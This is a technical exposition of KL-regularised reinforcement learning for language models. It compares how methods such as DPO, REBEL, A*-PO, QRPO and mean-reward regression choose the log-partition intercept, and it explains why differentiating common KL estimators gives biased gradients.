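$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - r(x,y) + c(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution that the training responses come from. If $c(x) = V^*(x)$, $\nu$ covers every response, and the network can represent $\pi^*$, then the loss is zero at $\pi^*$ and nowhere else. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.2$, the loss is zero when $\beta$ times the log-ratio is −0.249 for A, 0.251 for B and 0.751 for C. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they choose $c(x)$.

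### What a wrong intercept does

Suppose the intercept is $V^*(x) + e(x)$, where the error $e(x)$ does not depend on the sampled response. As Zhang shows, the gradient of the loss then changes by

$$e(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

If the responses come from the current policy, this is the mean score, which is zero. The error then does not affect the average gradient, which equals $-\nabla J$ for any intercept. The intercept acts as a baseline and changes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

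With responses from any other distribution, the error usually pushes the policy in a consistent direction. Suppose the responses come from the reference model and the current policy is the mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). With one logit per response, the mean score is the reference distribution minus the policy, (0.40, −0.21, −0.19). If the intercept is too low by 0.1, the descent direction gains an extra term of 0.1 times this vector, which raises the logit of A and lowers those of B and C. An intercept that is too low therefore pulls the policy towards the distribution that generated the data, and one that is too high pushes it away.

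Losses that divide each response's term by its length $T$ are an exception. The error then contributes $e(x)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi/T]$ even with fresh responses, which is $e(x)$ times the gradient of the average of $1/T$. An intercept that is too low favours short responses.

### Comparing two responses to the same prompt

Subtracting the equations for two responses $y^+$ and $y^-$ removes $\log Z(x)$:

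$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+|x)}{\pi^*(y^-|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big].$$

REBEL (2024) fits this equation by least squares. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) uses the equation when the data record only which response people preferred. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It replaces the reward difference with the right-hand side of the equation, using the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences. It doesn't need a reward model or new responses.

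When each prompt has more than two responses, REBEL's squared error can be averaged over all pairs in the group. Zhang shows that this average is proportional to the variance of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ within the group. Comparing pairs therefore amounts to using the group's mean of this quantity as the intercept. A group with only one response provides no training signal because its variance is always zero.

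The drawback is that differences do not determine the level of either probability. Suppose the data for our example contain only A and B. The pairwise loss is zero at $\pi^* = (0.259, 0.315, 0.426)$, but also at (0.009, 0.011, 0.980), because the odds of B against A are the same. C is the best response here, but the loss would allow the same shift towards C if it were gibberish, since C is not in the data. Regression with the correct intercept would fix A at 0.259 and B at 0.315, leaving 0.426 for everything else.

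Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, argue for using absolute rewards over pairwise comparisons. They cite evidence that pairwise training often lowers the probabilities of both responses, shifting probability towards text outside the data. They also note that the loss can lower the probability of one response even when both are better than what the model currently writes.

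### Learning the intercept

A second network, the value network, can predict the intercept from the prompt. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) attributes this approach for language models to a 2024 paper on offline regularised reinforcement learning and traces it back to work from 2017. When the policy and the value network are trained jointly, they minimise the same squared error. For a fixed policy, the best prediction is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which changes as the policy trains and equals $V^*(x)$ only once the policy has reached $\pi^*$.

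Zhang describes two ways to learn $V^*(x)$ itself. If rewards are 0 or 1, a classifier can predict the probability $p(x)$ that the reference model answers correctly, and the intercept follows from

$$V^*(x) = \beta\log\big(1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

The intercept from this formula is not very sensitive to errors in the predicted success rate. Predicting half the true rate lowers the intercept by at most $\beta\log 2$, or 0.14 at $\beta = 0.2$. For other bounded rewards, a network can predict the average of $e^{(r-M)/\beta}$, where $M$ is the highest possible reward. The intercept is then $M$ plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the prediction. Training the network on the rewards themselves would make it predict the mean reward instead.

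With one response per prompt, all these predictors depend on generalising from other prompts. A flexible enough network can memorise the residual of each training response, which leaves the policy with no signal. Zhang therefore recommends fitting the predictors of $V^*(x)$ on separate data and freezing them before they score the policy's responses.

### Estimating it before training

If the reference model is fixed, so is $V^*(x)$, and a developer can estimate it once for each training prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called A\*-PO. The method draws eight responses per prompt from the reference model and takes the logarithm of the average exponential, which is the biased estimate from the previous section. For each update during training, the current policy generates one response per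 prompt, and the log-ratio regression uses the stored estimate.

The estimate uses $\beta = 0.5$, however, while training uses $\beta = 0.001$. The larger value makes the estimate stable because, with rewards of 0 and 1, the exponentials range only from 1 to 7.4. The bias is about 0.02 when half of the responses are correct. With $\beta = 0.001$, the estimate would be almost exactly the best reward among the eight responses.

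The drawback is that the intercept is computed at a different $\beta$ from the one used in the regression. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, $V^*$ is 0.717 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.999 at $\beta = 0.001$. If the regression uses $\beta = 0.001$ with an intercept of 0.717, its target log-ratio is 283 for every correct response. No policy can more than double the probability of every correct response, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.69. The method can still work because it samples responses from the current policy, so an intercept error does not change the average gradient. The stored value then serves as a baseline, and its accuracy as an estimate of $V^*$ matters little.

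The results fit this reading. Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on competition mathematics and compared A\*-PO with REBEL and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.2% of MATH500 test problems when trained with A\*-PO, 74.6% with REBEL, and 73.2% with GRPO using two responses per prompt. At 3 billion parameters, REBEL was slightly ahead of A\*-PO, at 67.0% against 66.2%, and at 1.5 billion all three methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

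The choice of intercept matters more when the data are old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the A\*-PO loss to responses from a lagged copy of the model, which also serves as the reference model. It estimates $V^*$ from the group of responses to each prompt. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on a stored mixture of demonstrations, reference responses, and old and new samples from the policy. It uses the same $\beta$ to estimate $V^*$ and to fit the regression. This is safer with such data because a mismatch would bias the updates.

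### Transforming rewards into quantiles

Since $Z(x)$ is an average over the reference model's responses, it depends only on the distribution of their rewards. Matrenok and colleagues use this to avoid estimating it. They replace each reward by its quantile, the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

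If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1, for every prompt and every reward function. The partition function is then a simple integral:

$$Z(x) = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives an intercept of 0.770 for all prompts.

The method, QRPO, still needs samples because the quantiles are unknown. For each prompt, it scores a set of reference responses in advance and estimates $q$ as the fraction that score no higher than the training response. This estimate is a plain average with no exponential, and with 100 reference responses its standard deviation is at most 0.05. By contrast, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of $Z$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$.

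The transformation changes the objective. A prompt on which the best response is barely better than the average gets the same spread of quantiles as one with large differences in quality. The target policy also has the same KL divergence from the reference model on every prompt, about $-1-\log\beta$, or 1.30 at $\beta = 0.1$. This may be desirable if the reward model's scale varies arbitrarily between prompts, but it discards information if the scale is meaningful. Matrenok and colleagues also describe further transformations of the quantiles that keep $Z$ computable.

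The formula fails if many responses have the same reward. In the three-response example, 90% of the reference model's responses are A, so they all have the same reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, the true partition function of the quantile rewards is about 95, while the formula gives 29. For rewards with only a few possible values, such as right or wrong, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the average directly.

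The QRPO paper compares the method with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a length-normalised variant of DPO. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, to 30.2% with DPO and to 26.1% with REBEL. In chat, QRPO and REBEL showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. Since REBEL is pairwise, like DPO and SimPO, this advantage probably comes from using the reward's size instead of reducing the reward to a preference, and not from the intercept.

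### Replacing it with the mean reward

The simplest estimate of $V^*(x)$ is the average reward of the sampled responses. According to Xu and colleagues, Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained this way. In each round of training, the policy at the start of the round, $\pi_t$, generates the responses and also serves as the reference model. The estimate is good for large $\beta$, because $V^*(x)$ is then roughly the mean reward plus the reward's variance divided by $2\beta$. For the small values in common use, it can be far too low. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.2$, it is 0.055 instead of 0.249.

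Xu and colleagues work out which policy minimises the resulting loss. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward minus its mean, and $u(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$. Setting every $u$ to $\Delta/\beta$ would make the loss zero, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one. A multiplier $\lambda$ on the normalisation constraint gives the condition

$$u(y) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}e^{u(y)} = \frac{\Delta(y)}{\beta}.$$

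To solve an equation with $u$ both inside and outside an exponential, one needs the Lambert-W function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\Delta(y)}{\beta} - W\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\Big)\Big).$$

The exact target policy subtracts the same $\log Z$ from every response's exponent. Here the subtracted amount grows with the reward, so the best responses gain less. In the example, the solution is (0.579, 0.326, 0.095), whereas the exact target is (0.259, 0.315, 0.426).

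The same policy maximises a different objective exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) - \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t).$$

The additional chi-squared penalty discourages large increases in the probability of rare responses. This pulls the policy towards the sampler, as we would expect from an intercept that is too low.

Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the success rate of $\pi_t$. The table shows the factor by which each update multiplies a response's probability. The formulas for the mean reward are approximations that hold when $\beta$ is much smaller than $p$.

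| Response | With the exact log Z | With the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\dfrac{1}{p+(1-p)e^{-1/\beta}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{p}-\dfrac{1-p}{p}e^{-p/\beta}$ |
| Wrong | $\dfrac{e^{-1/\beta}}{p+(1-p)e^{-1/\beta}}$ | $e^{-p/\beta}$ |

The important difference, between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{-p/\beta}$, is large on hard prompts. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exact update takes any success rate above 1% to more than 99.9% in one round. Solving the Lambert-W equation numerically gives a success rate of 38% for a prompt that starts at 1%, 74% for one at 5%, and 99% for one at 20%.

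The extra penalty remains even when $\beta$ is tiny, because its weight $\lambda/(2\beta)$ approaches $p(1-p)/2$. Moving all probability to the correct responses, in their existing proportions, gives a chi-squared divergence of $1/p - 1$. The penalty is therefore $(1-p)^2/2$, which offsets nearly half of the gain in reward if $p$ is small.

Caution is useful because the exact target is hard to estimate. For example, in a group of 16 responses with $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the intercept for a wrong response can be estimated from the other 15. If none of them is correct, which happens 46% of the time, the target log-ratio is 0 whether the method uses an estimate of $\log Z$ or the mean reward. If one is correct, the target is −17.3 with the estimate of $\log Z$ but only −1.3 with the mean reward. Xu and colleagues find that estimating $\log Z$ becomes reliable only when the number of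 responses exceeds roughly $1/p$.

### How the mean-reward version performed

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The formulas above apply to these rewards with $\beta$ halved. Each round used 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, split into 16 updates, so most updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts.

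| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a GRPO variant that weights whole responses | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.5 | – |
| Mean-reward regression, best β | 19.6 | 44.0 |

Mean-reward regression scored far higher than GRPO on both models. On the smaller model, a plain policy gradient with fresh responses came within about a point of mean-reward regression, so most of the difference seems to come from GRPO's poor performance on old responses. On the larger model, GSPO did as well as mean-reward regression. The smaller model scored 19.6 at $\beta = 0.005$, 17.6 at 0.01 and 19.6 at 0.02, which suggests that differences of two points may be noise.

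The comparison with estimating $\log Z$ is less precise, because Xu and colleagues report it only as training curves for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training with the estimate was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\beta$, while training with the mean reward remained stable.

It is unclear how much of this the Lambert-W solution explains. The solution holds when the loss is fully minimised, and 16 small updates may not get close to that point. At the first update of a round, all log-ratios are zero, so the mean-reward loss has the same gradient as an ordinary policy gradient with a mean-reward baseline. But Xu and colleagues recorded the largest falls in probability within a round, and these were smaller with the mean reward than with the estimate of $\log Z$ and grew as accuracy improved, as the theory predicts.

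### Profiling out the intercept

Another option is to treat the intercept as a free parameter and solve for its best value at the current policy, which statisticians call profiling. Suppose the responses come from a sampler $\pi_{\text{samp}}$ that also serves as the reference model. The squared error is smallest when the intercept equals the average of the remaining terms:

$$c_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{samp}}}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y|x)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{samp}}}[r(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{samp}}\|\pi).$$

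The formula for the intercept contains no exponential. At the start of a round, the KL term is zero and the intercept is the mean reward. The KL term grows as the policy moves away from the sampler, and at the target policy the intercept equals $V^*(x)$, which in the example is $0.055 + 0.2\times 0.972 = 0.249$. Replacing the intercept with the mean reward omits this KL term and so changes the solution. Zhang proves that, if the model can represent $\pi^*$, the profiled loss is zero only at $\pi^*$.

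The right average depends on which policy generated the responses. *Advantage Matching*, from November 2026, uses responses sampled from the current policy. Averaging the same expression over these gives the mean reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the objective $J(\pi)$ and equals $V^*(x)$ when $\pi$ is the target policy. The method computes the average for each response from the other responses in its group.

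In its experiments, however, the intercept did better without the KL term. In a comparison of four losses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 responses per prompt and slightly old data, the average score on six mathematics tests was 43.2 with the mean reward as intercept and 41.5 with the KL term included. Since $\beta$ was 0.001, a divergence of 100 would move the intercept by only 0.1, so the KL term can't have been large and the difference may be partly noise. The main results also use the mean reward, and exceed GRPO's by about two to three points on mathematics with three models and by one to two points on programming with two.

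### A version that needs one response per prompt

For complete responses, the profiled intercept requires a group, because one response reveals neither the mean reward nor the KL divergence between response distributions. Zhang avoids this by working token by token. At each prefix $s$, the signal is the sampler's advantage $A(s,w)$: the expected final reward if the sampler continues after token $w$, minus its expected reward from $s$. The target $\pi^+$ at that prefix satisfies

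$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^+(w|s)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(w|s)} = A(s,w) - \beta\log Z(s).$$

When both sides are averaged over tokens from the sampler, the advantage averages to zero and the log-ratio averages to minus a KL divergence, so $\log Z(s) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{samp}}(\cdot|s)\|\pi^+(\cdot|s))$. Profiling replaces $\pi^+$ in this formula with the current policy. The resulting value depends only on the next-token distributions of the sampler and the current policy, which a program can compute or sample from without generating another response.

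The advantages are still unknown, but they telescope. Each is the expected reward after a token minus the expected reward before it, so over a response they add up to the final reward $R$ minus the sampler's expected reward for the prompt, $V_{\text{samp}}(x)$. Adding up the equations for all tokens gives one residual per response:

$$R - V_{\text{samp}}(x) - \beta\sum_t\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y_t|s_t)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{samp}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

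*Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives this residual and proves that minimising its average square gives the same unique policy as solving the problem separately at every prefix. Zhang then shows that $V_{\text{samp}}(x)$ is unnecessary. The bracket has mean zero at every prefix for any policy, so its derivative also has mean zero, and a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels from the average gradient. Without $V_{\text{samp}}(x)$, this is the residual whose KL terms were estimated from extra tokens in the previous section. One response gives an unbiased gradient estimate, without a value network or a group of responses.

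The method fits a different target, though. The sampler's advantage is calculated with later tokens drawn from the sampler, rather than from the improved policy as in the soft Bellman equation. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the advantages are 0.25 for a first a and 0.5 for a second. The probability of aa is therefore 0.644 under the token-level target, compared with 0.711 under $\pi^*$. Further rounds, each with the new policy as sampler, would raise this probability again.

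Zhang's paper contains no large-scale evaluation and lists one as a next step. Song and colleagues did run experiments, but with a loss several approximations away from the residual above. They estimate $V_{\text{samp}}(x)$ from 16 responses per prompt, divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and keep the residual at its value for $\pi = \pi_{\text{samp}}$, which removes the log-ratio from it. They also merge all tokens except the sampled one into a single category when computing the KL. What is left is close to GRPO, with a different weight on each token:

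$$\frac{1+\epsilon-\pi_{\text{samp}}(y_t|s_t)}{1+\epsilon-\pi(y_t|s_t)},\qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

GRPO's weight is the ratio of a token's current probability to its earlier one. If a rare token's probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, GRPO's weight is 2 and the new weight is 1.01.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained with this loss averaged 50.5% on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, compared with 39.5% for a version of GRPO and 47.4% for the best of the other three methods. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint, which Song and colleagues chose using the same problems. After the full 400 training steps, their method scored 49.4% and the strongest alternative 45.5%. Because the tested loss no longer contains the log-ratio residual, these gains are evidence for the token weights but provide little evidence about the exact objective or about training with one response per prompt.

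## Why can differentiating a KL estimate give the wrong gradient?

Most training software maximises $J$ directly instead of fitting log-ratios. It uses responses from the current policy to estimate the gradients of the mean reward and of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Adding a sample estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiating it automatically usually gives the wrong gradient for the KL term, even if the estimate itself is unbiased, and using more samples does not correct the error. Tang and Munos found this method in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the pseudocode of GRPO.

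### The two parts of the gradient

Let $f_\theta(y)$ be any quantity that depends on both the response and the parameters. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f_\theta(y)] = \sum_y f_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\pi + \sum_y \pi\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta\big].$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build their derivations on this identity in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. The first term, the score-function part, arises because the parameters affect which responses the policy generates. The second, the path-wise part, arises because they also affect the value of $f$ for a given response. If $f$ is a fixed reward, it does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient has only the first part.

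For the KL divergence, $f$ is the log-ratio $\ell(y) = \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. Its derivative is the score, because the reference model does not depend on $\theta$, and the average score is zero. The path-wise part therefore vanishes, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Automatic differentiation computes only the path-wise part of the gradient. By the time the software differentiates the loss, the sampled responses are fixed lists of tokens. It has no record of how the parameters influenced the sampling, so it only differentiates $f$ at those responses.

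### Three estimates as losses and as rewards

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman compared three ways to estimate the KL divergence from a response drawn from $\pi$. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, they are

$$k_1 = \ell,\qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\,\ell^2,\qquad k_3 = \ell + u - 1.$$

The average of $u$ under $\pi$ is 1, so $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$, and both are unbiased, while $k_2$ is biased. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative, and it is less noisy when the two models are close. It therefore looks like the best choice for estimating the KL value. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO adopted $k_3$ for this reason, but a good estimate of a value need not have a good gradient.

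Differentiating each estimate at a sampled response gives a coefficient times the score:

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi,\qquad \nabla k_2 = \ell\,\nabla\log\pi,\qquad \nabla k_3 = (1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The average of the first is zero. A penalty of this kind adds noise to training and exerts no pull towards the reference model, which does not even appear in the formula. The second has exactly the right average. For the third, the 1 averages out and the rest is

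$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,\nabla\log\pi\Big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi),$$

the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

The alternative is to put the estimate in the reward, where the software treats its value as a constant and multiplies it by the score. This keeps the score-function part of the gradient and drops the path-wise part. The table compares both uses on the three-response example at $\pi = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.348. Each response has its own logit, so if $c_i$ is the coefficient that multiplies the score of response $i$, the average gradient with respect to that response's logit is $\pi_i(c_i - \bar{c})$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average coefficient under $\pi$. The true gradient is (−0.452, 0.257, 0.195).

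| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient as a loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.348 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.452, 0.257, 0.195) |
| k2 | 0.532 | (−0.452, 0.257, 0.195) | (−0.270, 0.058, 0.212) |
| k3 | 0.348 | (−0.300, 0.210, 0.090) | (−0.152, 0.047, 0.105) |

Two of the six combinations are correct: $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ as a loss. Liu and colleagues prove that they are equivalent when the responses come from the current policy. For complete responses, their gradients agree on every sample, since both multiply the score by the log-ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, puts $k_1$ in the reward. In practice the two can still behave differently, because PPO-style software normalises and clips the reward, including the penalty, but doesn't apply these steps to a separate loss.

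The only biased estimate, $k_2$, works as a loss because, apart from a factor of $\beta$, it is the log-ratio regression of the previous section with the reward and the intercept set to zero. With fresh responses, the gradient of that regression is always $-\nabla J$. This works only if the missing part is not added back. Adding the two gradients in the $k_2$ row gives (−0.722, 0.315, 0.407), which is the true gradient of half the mean squared log-ratio, not of the KL divergence.

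For $k_1$ and $k_3$, the two gradients in each row add up to the true one. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that adding an unbiased estimate to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. Multiplying the estimate by $\pi/\mathrm{sg}(\pi)$ before differentiating has the same effect, because this factor always equals 1 but its derivative is the score, which supplies the missing part. With $k_3$, the coefficient becomes $k_3 + 1 - u$, which equals $\ell$. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the software library verl offers a third fix, $k_2 - \mathrm{sg}(k_2) + \mathrm{sg}(k_3)$, which has the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$.

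Using $k_3$ only in the reward is worse than the table suggests. Its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Near the reference model the two terms almost cancel, and further away the second can dominate. Suppose the policy has moved to (0.01, 0.09, 0.90), where A is ninety times rarer than under the reference model. The log-ratio of A is −4.5, so subtracting the log-ratio from the reward makes A more likely. But $k_3$ is 84.5 for A, far above its average of 4.0, so subtracting $k_3$ makes A rarer still. This may be why training collapsed when Shah and colleagues used $k_3$ only in the reward for language models.

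They also measured the biases in a model small enough to compute the gradient exactly. The model generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and two parameters determine how the probability of a one depends on the number of ones so far. They ran 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each. The estimated gradient stayed close to the exact gradient only with $k_1$ in the reward, and the bias was largest with $k_3$ in the reward.

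### Where training with k3 ends up

A $k_3$ loss does restrain the policy, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ is also smallest at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a side effect of the term $u - 1$, which is there to reduce noise. The term's average is always zero, so the score-function and path-wise parts of its gradient cancel, but the software computes only the path-wise part. Tang and Munos multiply $u - 1$ by a constant $c$ and show that the estimate stays unbiased for any $c$, but as a loss it gives $c$ times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the least noisy estimate has $c = 1.54$, so a programmer who tuned $c$ to minimise the noise would unintentionally strengthen the penalty by 54%.

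Once there is a reward, the two penalties lead to different policies. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ with a multiplier $\lambda$ for normalisation gives the condition $r + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi = \lambda$, and hence

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}.$$

The multiplier must exceed the highest reward, and a binary search finds the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares this policy with the target policy in the running example. The last column gives the original objective $J$ for both.

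| β | Target policy π* | Optimum with a k3 loss | J (π*, k3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.837, 0.138, 0.025) | (0.789, 0.140, 0.071) | 0.073, 0.044 |
| 0.2 | (0.259, 0.315, 0.426) | (0.180, 0.036, 0.785) | 0.249, 0.182 |
| 0.05 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | (0.045, 0.009, 0.946) | 0.770, 0.743 |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy trained with $k_3$ has a lower objective than the reference model, whose objective is 0.055. At $\beta = 0.2$, it gives C almost twice the intended probability and makes B rarer than the reference model does, although B's reward is well above average. At $\beta = 0.05$, it still answers A 4.5% of the time, whereas the target policy would do so about twice in ten million responses. At $\beta = 10$, both policies are so close to the reference model that they agree to three decimals.

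This pattern comes from the coefficients. When the policy strongly favours a response that the reference model rarely gives, the correct coefficient $\ell$ keeps growing, but $1-u$ never exceeds 1, so the $k_3$ penalty does little to stop the policy from going further. Liu and colleagues note that this situation is common late in training. When the policy has nearly abandoned a response, $\ell$ falls slowly while $1-u$ falls steeply. At (0.01, 0.09, 0.90), for example, the coefficient for a draw of A is −4.5 with the log-ratio and −89 with $k_3$.

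Such draws also make the gradient noisy. The variance of the $k_3$ coefficient equals $\chi^2(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is 80 at this policy, compared with 2.4 for the log-ratio. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the variance is 0.38 for $k_3$ and 0.94 for the log-ratio, so $k_3$ has the lower variance as long as the policy gives reasonable probability to every output that the reference model does. For developers who value stability most, Liu and colleagues suggest penalties with bounded coefficients, such as the squared-error penalty in the MiniMax-01 model.

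### Experiments with 100 responses

Tang and Munos tested these predictions on a problem with 100 possible responses, small enough to compute exact gradients. They drew the reference model's logits from a standard normal distribution and added independent standard normal noise to get the starting policy. They first measured the error of the estimated gradient. The error kept falling with more samples when they used the log-ratio as the coefficient, but levelled off because of the bias when they used $k_1$ or $k_3$ as a loss.

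The second test minimised the KL divergence alone, with a learning rate of 1 and four samples per step by default. The correct estimate moved the policy towards the reference model. The $k_3$ loss did so more slowly, and with the $k_1$ loss the divergence grew. The $k_1$ updates average zero, but they still move the parameters at random, and a random walk in 100 dimensions is unlikely to head towards the reference model.

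The third test started the policy at the reference model and added a reward, again drawn from a normal distribution for each response. Tang and Munos tracked $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the distance to the target policy. With the correct estimate, this distance fell to a level that depended on the number of samples per step, and was lower with 64 samples than with four. Some error remained, presumably because the learning rate stayed constant. With either of the other two losses, the policy never got closer to $\pi^*$ than it was at the start. They also measured the distance to the $k_3$ optimum, and found that the policy trained with $k_3$ approached that optimum and came closer with more samples, so larger batches don't correct the error.

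### How one token changes the cost of later ones

For text, the usual implementation computes one of these estimates at every token and adds up the derivatives. Even with the correct coefficient at each token, the sum is only part of the gradient, because it omits the effect of changing an early token's probability on how often each later prefix occurs.

The two-token example shows that the local gradient omits the first token's effect on later divergence. Suppose the reference model chooses a or b with equal probability at each step. The policy does the same, except that after an initial a it writes another a 90% of the time. The two models have the same first-token distribution, so the local gradient for that choice is zero. But starting with a leads to a divergence of 0.368 at the second token, while starting with b leads to none. The true derivative with respect to the logit of the first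 a is $0.25\times 0.368 \approx 0.092$, so the penalty should make an initial a less likely.

To include this effect, treat the response as one action again. Its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios $\ell_t$, and its score is the sum of the token scores:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_s \ell_s\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big)\Big].$$

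Now multiply out the brackets. If $s < t$, the prefix already determines $\ell_s$ before the model picks token $t$, and the average score of token $t$ given its prefix is zero, so the product averages to zero. Removing these terms gives what Tang and Munos call the cumulative estimate:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

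The cumulative estimate multiplies the score at each token $t$ by the log-ratios at tokens $s \geq t$. The terms with $s = t$ are the local gradient, and those with $s > t$ account for the later prefixes. For a response of 1,000 tokens, multiplying every score by every log-ratio gives a million products, of which the cumulative estimate includes 500,500 and the local estimate includes 1,000.

For text, using $k_1$ in the reward is equivalent to using $k_2$ as a loss if $k_2$ is half the square of the summed log-ratios. A token-by-token loss instead sums half the square of each token's log-ratio, which gives only the local gradient.

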